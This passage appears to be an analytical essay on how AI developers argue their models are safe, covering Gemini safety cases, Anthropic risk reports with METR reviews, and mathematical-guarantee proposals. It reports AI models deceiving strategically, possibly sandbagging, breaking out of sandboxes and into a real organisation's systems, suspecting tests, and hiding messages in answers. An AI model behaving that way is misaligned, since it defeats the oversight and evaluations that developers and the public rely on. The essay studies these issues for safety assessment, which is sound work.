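If the paper was research, some of the reviewers' complaints are harsh. The reviewers wanted a log of hazards, numerical risk targets and an estimate of the remaining risk, as an aircraft maker would provide. They say that they applied the standards for a deployment decision, and that the gaps reflect the state of the field more than anything specific to Google.

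### Testing at the end or care throughout

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases present a system as safe because the developer couldn't find problems with it at release, when they ought to show that the developer made careful decisions from the start. In their comparison, aircraft engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but this is one step among many, and the aircraft is safe because of the choices they made while designing it rather than because it passed a test.

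For an AI model, those choices might include leaving material about weapons out of the training data. Managers might also have to decide whether to develop a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify such hazards early, reduce them where they can, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro case is open to this objection because it relies almost entirely on test scores. Barrett and colleagues add that scores for one version of a model are weak evidence about the next unless the company carefully controls its updates. A model that helps write Google's software might also be able to tamper with the tests.

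Feakins and colleagues are right that a test at the end is weak evidence by itself. But their comparison with a propeller overstates the value of a record of careful decisions. Such a record would prove less about an AI model, because engineers know a good deal about which designs survive a bird strike, while nobody knows which training decisions reliably prevent scheming.

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind writes that its reinforcement learning penalised long reasoning but, with minor exceptions, did not otherwise base rewards on what the model wrote in its reasoning. This matters to the safety case because a developer who rewards innocent-looking reasoning may teach the model to hide its intentions. The company also found 99.98% of the transcripts comprehensible. If the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case had included information like this and a check of the model's reasoning during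 the failed tasks, the suspicion of sandbagging would have been easier to dismiss.

### In defence of the case

Barrett and colleagues could list 20 doubts because Phuong and colleagues had written out their argument step by step and made their tests public. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit for a public justification of deploying a frontier model.

Phuong and colleagues raised ten serious doubts about their own safety case. For example, AI may act too fast for human oversight, companies may supervise it less closely than they supervise staff to save money, and it may have a narrow superhuman skill that reviewers can't follow. Unlike the Nimrod's open hazards, these doubts appeared in a public paper, but disclosing a hazard doesn't close it. Phuong and colleagues still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate how much risk these doubts left.

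Inability is also easier to test than good intent. A model that behaves well in a test may have good aims, or it may be scheming and waiting for a chance to act. To test inability, researchers can tell the model to try to cause harm and see how far it gets. They only have to guard against the model pretending to lack an ability, since it can't pretend to have one. They can make that deception harder, for instance by training a copy of the model on the tasks and checking whether its scores jump.

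An inability argument can still work when the evidence about a model's intent is bad. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but said severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness. That reply is reasonable if the tests are sound, but the case for tolerating the deception then rested entirely on 15 tasks, nine of which were nearly the same.

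### How the argument expires

An inability argument holds only until the model gains the missing ability. Barrett and colleagues consider this a fundamental concern, because Google will be trying to add many of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. A model that understands its own situation is a better assistant. Stealth depends partly on planning and understanding what other people know, and both are also useful for honest work.

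Phuong and colleagues limited their case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, or until about September 2025. Google has since repeated the tests on Deep Think, a model released in August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think solved three of the 11 awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks. The company left out a fifth stealth task because earlier models could already solve it, so two out of five is the fairer score. Deep Think matched people at Strategic Rule Breaking and came close to them at Cover Your Tracks, one of the two tasks the reviewers found most informative.

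Gemini 3 Pro had the same totals in November, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains on misalignment tests without giving details, and judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. Inconsistency is some protection against a scheming model that must succeed every time, but much less against one that has thousands of chances and needs to succeed only once.

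Google DeepMind's hacking tests show how quickly a safety margin can disappear. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hardest challenges in one set, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The company still concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level for hacking, because the model couldn't complete any of 13 new and more realistic challenges. Replacing a test that models have nearly beaten is sensible, and the company had begun work on the new set because it expected to need it. But a developer can always write a harder test, so it should also decide in advance what score would lead it to conclude that a model has reached the critical level.

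According to Deep Think's model card, the company also treated two gaps in its evidence differently. It could not rule out that the model had reached its critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it added safeguards before launch, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. Outside testing for deceptive behaviour was also unfinished, but the company relied on its own tests and added no safeguards for that risk. The difference is defensible, because experts had seen worrying signs about weapons and the awareness scores were low. It also means the company added safeguards in response to evidence of danger, not just a lack of evidence of safety.

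Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) describes what Google will do when it can no longer argue that a model is too incapable to be dangerous. A model reaches the new "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level when its abilities mean Google "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. Google will then periodically assess the risk, including the risk from its own high-risk uses of the model. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, notes that the company could define the level more precisely.

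This improves on a threshold with no consequences. But Google classes the new level as "tracked", a lower category than "critical", and its policy requires a safety case only for critical levels. A model could therefore become too capable for the inability argument of Phuong and colleagues to apply, and Google would not have to write another safety case about misalignment unless the model had also reached a critical level for speeding up or automating AI research. Google may also accept the risk from such a model if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. To support that judgement, Google would need evidence about what the model is inclined to do, which the inability argument did not require.

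## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind when they reviewed its safety case. Anthropic has been more open to review, publishing regular reports on the risk from its own models and giving METR private evidence to check them. In May, October and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. But in May METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not support that conclusion, and in October it found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment.

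A reviewer can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion if they have other evidence for it. In that case, an incident-based standard lets the company carry on. Under an assurance-based standard, someone has to decide whether the reviewer's evidence can replace the rejected argument, and for how long.

### The first reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It put the risk from the models in use in summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

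An internal team and METR both reviewed the pilot. The public version left out text that Anthropic thought would help people misuse the models or would reveal commercial secrets for too little public benefit. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all of this text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) also received sample data from alignment tests, which look for signs of misalignment in a model's behaviour, so it could check some of the evidence itself instead of relying on Anthropic's summary.

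Anthropic published two more reports in February 2026. One covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The other was a broader Risk Report, which Anthropic expected to repeat every three to six months.

METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report in March. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about evaluation awareness, which could make the alignment tests less reliable than Anthropic assumed. Anthropic gave METR a revised draft on 3 March, and METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see what the criticism changed. A reviewer applying a strict assurance standard would have gone further and given the alignment tests little credit until Anthropic showed that they work on a model that suspects it is being tested.

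At the time, neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's systems in January. The model was taking a security test, and the testers had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for such incidents missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The incident might not have changed the rating, but it was relevant to a report on whether that model would misbehave.

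Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is a useful but limited check on the method. Finding four out of four shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

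### The staff survey

The February Risk Report also covered the risk that a model could lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development in AI or another field. Anthropic judged this risk very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disagreed with the reasoning.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative.

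That last error matters more in a small survey than in a large one. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. If they are a random sample, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of its staff would say yes. If 19 say no and the one who didn't answer would have said yes, the bound is about 22%. Counting answers is also a poor way to find out what a model can do, because one employee who has watched it finish a month's worth of research knows more about its abilities than 19 who have never tried it on such work.

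METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked what might happen before full automation. A model that makes researchers much faster could contribute to the same danger while people still direct the work.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do the feared research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

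The lack of reports is better evidence here than it would be for most dangers. Claude Opus 4.6 had many users, and anyone who had automated a field of research with it would have had reasons to tell people. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the public would have heard nothing by May if the model had this ability. An assessor who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had it should then have lowered that to about 2%. This reasoning works only for a public model, because when only a company's own staff use a model, the public will probably hear nothing regardless of what it can do.

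Under a strict standard, an assessor would have sent the report back. METR's tests could have justified leaving Claude Opus 4.6 on sale in the meantime, since they addressed the model's actual abilities. But to use the same argument for a stronger model, Anthropic would have needed the larger survey and the earlier warning signs that METR recommended, along with an answer on partial automation.

### The August report, claim by claim

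Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment focused on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. The company raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing a catastrophe in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It thought the evidence might still support "very low" but had become less certain.

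Uncertainty alone can justify a higher rating. Suppose a company's best guess is that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that its methods are missing something and the true figure is 5%. The average is then 0.59%, nearly six times the best guess. Anthropic was right to count its doubts this way. But under its policy, any promise to delay depends mostly on what competitors are doing, not on this rating, so raising the rating mainly informed readers.

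The argument has eight main claims.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited capability |
| 2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed behaviour, including alignment tests |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Alignment tests and training history |
| 4. The expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Alignment tests |
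| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring and restrictions |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Monitoring and restrictions |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough | Judgement |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | A separate assessment |

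Claim 1 is an inability argument like Google DeepMind's. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Its earlier models did not turn out to have this kind of misalignment, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment was somewhat reassuring, the particular training of these models was somewhat unlikely to have produced it, and the alignment tests did not find it. The combined strength of this evidence depends on how independent the four lines are. If an assessor starts at a 20% probability of misalignment and each line independently halves the odds, the probability falls to about 1.5%. But if all four depend on the same ability to notice misalignment, together they may halve the odds only once, leaving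 the probability at about 11%. Experience with earlier models, for instance, is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed a problem in them.

Claims 5 and 6 concern what happens if a model does misbehave. Some of Anthropic's controls block a model's actions in advance, and others review its actions afterwards. A later review can limit harm only if the harm is reversible. Anthropic also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. This is hard to catch because no single piece of work has to look suspicious.

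In claim 6, Anthropic says its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if claim 3 is wrong and a model is thoroughly misaligned. For this worst kind of misalignment, the argument therefore depends heavily on the models' limited abilities and on the tests that found no such misalignment.

Safeguards also protect only where the company runs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights a disclosure elsewhere in the report that the classifiers introduced with Claude Opus 4 did not cover the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both, but an assessor who had given it full credit for its safeguards during those periods would have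 been wrong.

### What METR accepted in October

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. By Kaur's reasoning, a rating of "low" provides no evidence if the methods would have produced it whether the risk was low or higher.

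METR therefore relied mostly on claim 1, the claim most likely to fail as models improve. It had already had trouble measuring this in June, when METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement was reasonable, since the model still misread some subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. But the judgement also relied partly on the general trend and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

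The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted claims 5 and 6 too much.

Under a strict standard, claims 3 to 6 would have counted as unproven after this review. Anthropic could have kept using Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 based on claim 1, but it would have had to state in advance the level of ability at which that permission would end. Anthropic would then have needed better evidence about a more capable model's aims, or about the safeguards, before letting staff use it widely. The review would also have had to come sooner, because METR published it 97 days after the period it covered and Anthropic's staff were using the models throughout.

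### When a model suspects a test

METR's doubts about alignment tests come largely from evaluation awareness, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of alignment. A model may suspect it is being tested because a scenario is too neat or a temptation too convenient.

The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This suspicion may not have changed the model's behavior, but a cautious assessor can't assume that. If the assessor counts only the trials in which the model raised no suspicion, a clean record of 1,000 trials would shrink to about 40 at that rate.

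| Share of trials in which the model suspects a test | Trials that still count | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3.0% |
| 96% | 40 | 7.2% |

If a model suspects a test in 96% of trials, a tester would need about 25,000 clean trials to learn as much as 1,000 would show about a model that never suspects one. The number needed could be higher, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

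Anthropic's own results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret for the same reason. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, while Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39%. But compared with other recent Claude models, Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

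Some of the improvement is probably real. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and still scored 3.3%, so doing well on this test apparently doesn't require the extra suspicion. The comparison would be stronger if Anthropic had published separate results for the scenarios in which each model voiced no suspicion.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In one of Anthropic's security-test incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was about to publish a software package on the real internet. According to Anthropic, the model recognised that this would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" (quoted in a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress). A model trained on many artificial scenarios may learn that its actions have no consequences, so testers need to know how it acts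 when it mistakes a real situation for a test, or a test for a real situation.

### The early warning threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two.

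METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The criticism is fair because the public wording, though accurate as a best estimate, made a close result look like a clear negative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

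METR published a longer study on the same day. Its main estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

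With errors this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, these models would have counted as over the threshold. A strict standard would also have applied the consequences from July, about four months before Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold.

An early warning also loses value while people argue about it. METR's review came out 113 days after 15 July. If progress really had doubled in speed, Anthropic's models improved as much in that time as they previously would have in more than seven months.

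### How independent METR is

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. The veto power is still a problem, because readers can't easily tell whether a company has blocked a less favourable review.

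METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. For the November study, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

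In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

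Anthropic's conditions for independence require, among other things, that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet those conditions and still find it awkward to criticise friends. Its published reviews are some evidence against serious bias, since a seriously biased reviewer would be unlikely to have reported the miscounted survey answer or called the August report far from adequate. But in all three reviews METR accepted Anthropic's rating of the catastrophic risk, where bias would do the most damage. This agreement alone can't show whether METR is biased, because a low risk would explain it equally well.

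Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. A bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. A strict standard would need a reviewer whose refusal had consequences, or a regulator that acted on the review.

Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude. The review may help catch mistakes in the argument, but it is weak evidence on the central question, because a misaligned Claude would have a strong reason to approve of a report that called it safe.

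### Publishing the evidence

Even a fully independent reviewer would not remove the need to publish more evidence. Cotra concluded in September that, because methods are not settled, the field needs more published evidence before anyone can verify companies' claims. Financial auditors apply rules that other accountants share, but an evaluator of misalignment also has to choose the methods, so other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the choice was sound.

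METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers who might favour another interpretation can't test it against the redacted evidence. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

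Outsiders without the private data were also less able to see that progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a constant rate of progress apart from a single jump, and that the acceleration became clear only with the internal models included. He says Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help rivals do the same. But the company could publish more evidence about its alignment tests and monitoring failures, which would help competitors much less. For the rest, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Officials could then check the redacted evidence without publishing it, but they would need their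 own technical staff to avoid relying on METR's interpretation.

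## The proposal to require mathematical guarantees

Much of the evidence in METR's November study was open to interpretation. Some computer scientists want developers to supply evidence that leaves less room for argument, either a mathematical proof that a powerful system is safe or a proven upper limit on the chance that it causes harm. This is the strictest form of the assurance-based standard.

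AI can now write such proofs far more cheaply than people could in 2023. This helps most with software, where engineers can state exactly what a program should do. It helps much less with harms such as manipulation or new diseases, because the value of a proof depends on how accurately it defines harm and describes the world.

### The argument for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation that fits the axioms. They apply the theorem to computers, since even the largest has a finite number of states. If no proof exists that a computer obeys a safety rule, they reason, there must be some way to make it break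 the rule, and a hostile AGI may find it.

If a formal description of a computer meets a safety requirement, that can in principle be proved by checking every state. But a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody has a proof.

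Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed rules. An AI could write the program and the proof, but not the software that checks the proof. This division of work is the most attractive part of the plan, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. One widely used checker is 300 lines long, short enough for people to inspect, so they could accept a proof from an AI they don't trust.

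In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making AGI illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for drugs. The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't support requiring mathematical guarantees, because drug companies submit statistical evidence from clinical trials.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is less absolute, although Tegmark and Omohundro are among its co-authors. It proposes requiring high-assurance guarantees only above some level of risk or capability, and would accept a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm. It also recommends that developers keep using tests and other methods alongside proofs.

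### Three parts and their levels

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces a certificate that others can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of their levels.

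| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect | 3: a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a panel of people judges safety | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
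| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proved bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where it is at least possible to measure how much the search has not yet covered. Automated attacks on a chatbot reach only level 4. A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

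### A proof about a refrigerator

Suppose a clinic must keep its vaccines between 2°C and 8°C. A controller reads the thermometer once a minute. If the reading is above 5°C, the controller runs the compressor for the next minute. Otherwise, it switches the compressor off.

The specification is that the true temperature stays between 2°C and 8°C. The world model makes three claims:

- The thermometer is never wrong by more than 0.5°C.
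- With the compressor on, the temperature falls by between 0.1°C and 0.5°C a minute.
- With the compressor off, it rises by between zero and 0.3°C a minute.

Suppose the true temperature is between 4°C and 5.8°C at the start of some minute. If the compressor comes on, the reading was above 5°C, so the true temperature was above 4.5°C. It falls by at most 0.5°C and ends the minute above 4°C. If the compressor stays off, the true temperature was at most 5.5°C, so it ends the minute no higher than 5.8°C. In both cases the temperature is still between 4°C and 5.8°C, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute, so a refrigerator that starts in this range never leaves it.

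This covers every possible sequence of thermometer errors, which no test could. It also doesn't require anyone to know the exact temperature or how well the door seals. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation, meaning that its claims are loose but true.

If a nurse props the door open on a hot day, the temperature may rise even with the compressor on and spoil the vaccines, although the proof is still valid. The specification also covers less than the clinic wants, because a refrigerator full of expired vaccine would satisfy it.

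Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting the guarantee to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step per minute, a year has 525,600 steps, so an ε of one in a million gives a guarantee of only 59% for the year. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 52 million.

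To establish that figure by observation, the clinic would need about 157 million minutes without an error, by the rule of three, which is equivalent to monitoring 300 refrigerators for a year. So the clinic still has to count failures after writing the proof, but of the model instead of the controller. If it later changes the controller, it can write a new proof and reuse the measurements.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is wrong. An alarm could sound whenever the temperature rose while the compressor was on, so staff could move the vaccines in time. Where switching the system off would be dangerous, as in a moving car, they want a trustworthy backup to take over.

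### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known proof about working software is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Klein (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. Later proofs show that the kernel can stop one program from changing another's data without permission, and that the machine code behaves as the original proof assumes.

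According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in its about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, quotes a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, or 10 to 30 in ordinary code of this size. Over the same period, people found defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, from boot code to assumptions about hardware. Much like Kaur's positive control, these defects show that testing and use could reveal bugs where they existed, which makes it less likely that the verified code has a clean record only because nobody looked hard enough.

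The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* clearly lists what the proofs leave out, including about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. The proofs also assume that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. They don't rule out timing leaks, in which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

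Heiser also explains that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal and there is nothing exact to compare the specification with. The 737 MAX software could have passed formal verification, since it did what its specification required.

The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,500 lines of code. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as large would therefore take about 1,100 person-years, or at best 110 if engineers could split it into ten separate parts. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, so most developers never considered verifying them.

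### Harms that are hard to specify

Andrew Dickson, the most thorough critic of these proposals, begins *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) with the point that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers proved that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

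Dickson thinks the gap is far wider for the dangers people fear most from AI. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier would need a model of what it does to a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state in enormous detail. Misinformation has no clear definition, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

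Ammann replies that safety doesn't require an exact prediction. A verifier could compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which may be acceptable.

The reply refutes Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do. But a check for infection would miss other harms, such as toxins that kill without infecting anyone. The biology is also very difficult. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that such proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a machine that will not make pathogens on a fixed list. This is much more practical, but it would not stop an AI that designed a pathogen nobody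 had listed.

Even software can be hard to specify when the harm falls on someone else's system. In the comments on Dickson's post, a reader who favours proof-carrying code asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. The program might do this through a series of requests that each look harmless, and a proof that ruled this out would need a description of every other system the program might reach.

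Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. The first answer is fair, but the second is weaker because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a proof has to cover every such route.

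People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for any behaviour within some range instead of predicting what a person will do. But if the range includes everything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer, almost no useful answer is provably safe, because someone could misuse even a street map or a chemistry lesson. If the range is narrower, someone has to justify excluding the other behaviour. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. I have seen no answer that would work for a general-purpose assistant, and Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots.

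### Proving the gatekeeper instead

Proofs about large neural networks are also difficult because nobody can read the networks' workings as they would read a program. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and expect powerful systems with proofs to be mostly ordinary code, which AI would write directly or extract from a trained network. Tegmark's example is a network, vastly simpler than a language model, that had learned to add. An automated tool turned it into a short program, and a verifier proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly.

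A more practical answer is to prove something about a small gatekeeper that can overrule the network, instead of about the network itself. Suppose the clinic wants a neural network to run its refrigerator and save electricity. Each minute, the gatekeeper lets the network control the compressor only if the thermometer reads between 3°C and 7.2°C. The true temperature is then between 2.5°C and 7.7°C. Whatever the network does, the temperature can fall by at most 0.5°C or rise by at most 0.3°C before the next check, so it stays between 2°C and 8°C. Outside that range of readings, the original controller takes over and brings the temperature back.

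Nobody has to prove anything about the network, which could be faulty or even malicious. Ammann describes a similar design that looks two steps ahead. It resembles the simple second system at Sizewell B, and also depends on being able to measure the danger and having a safe fallback. Ammann suggests electrical grids and supply chains as uses.

A clever AI might still hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes the check. Ammann proposes accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If instead 1,024 delivery schedules met the specification, the AI's choice among them could convey ten bits. Most practical problems have many acceptable answers, so this defence would often have to let some hidden information through.

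### AI that writes its own proofs

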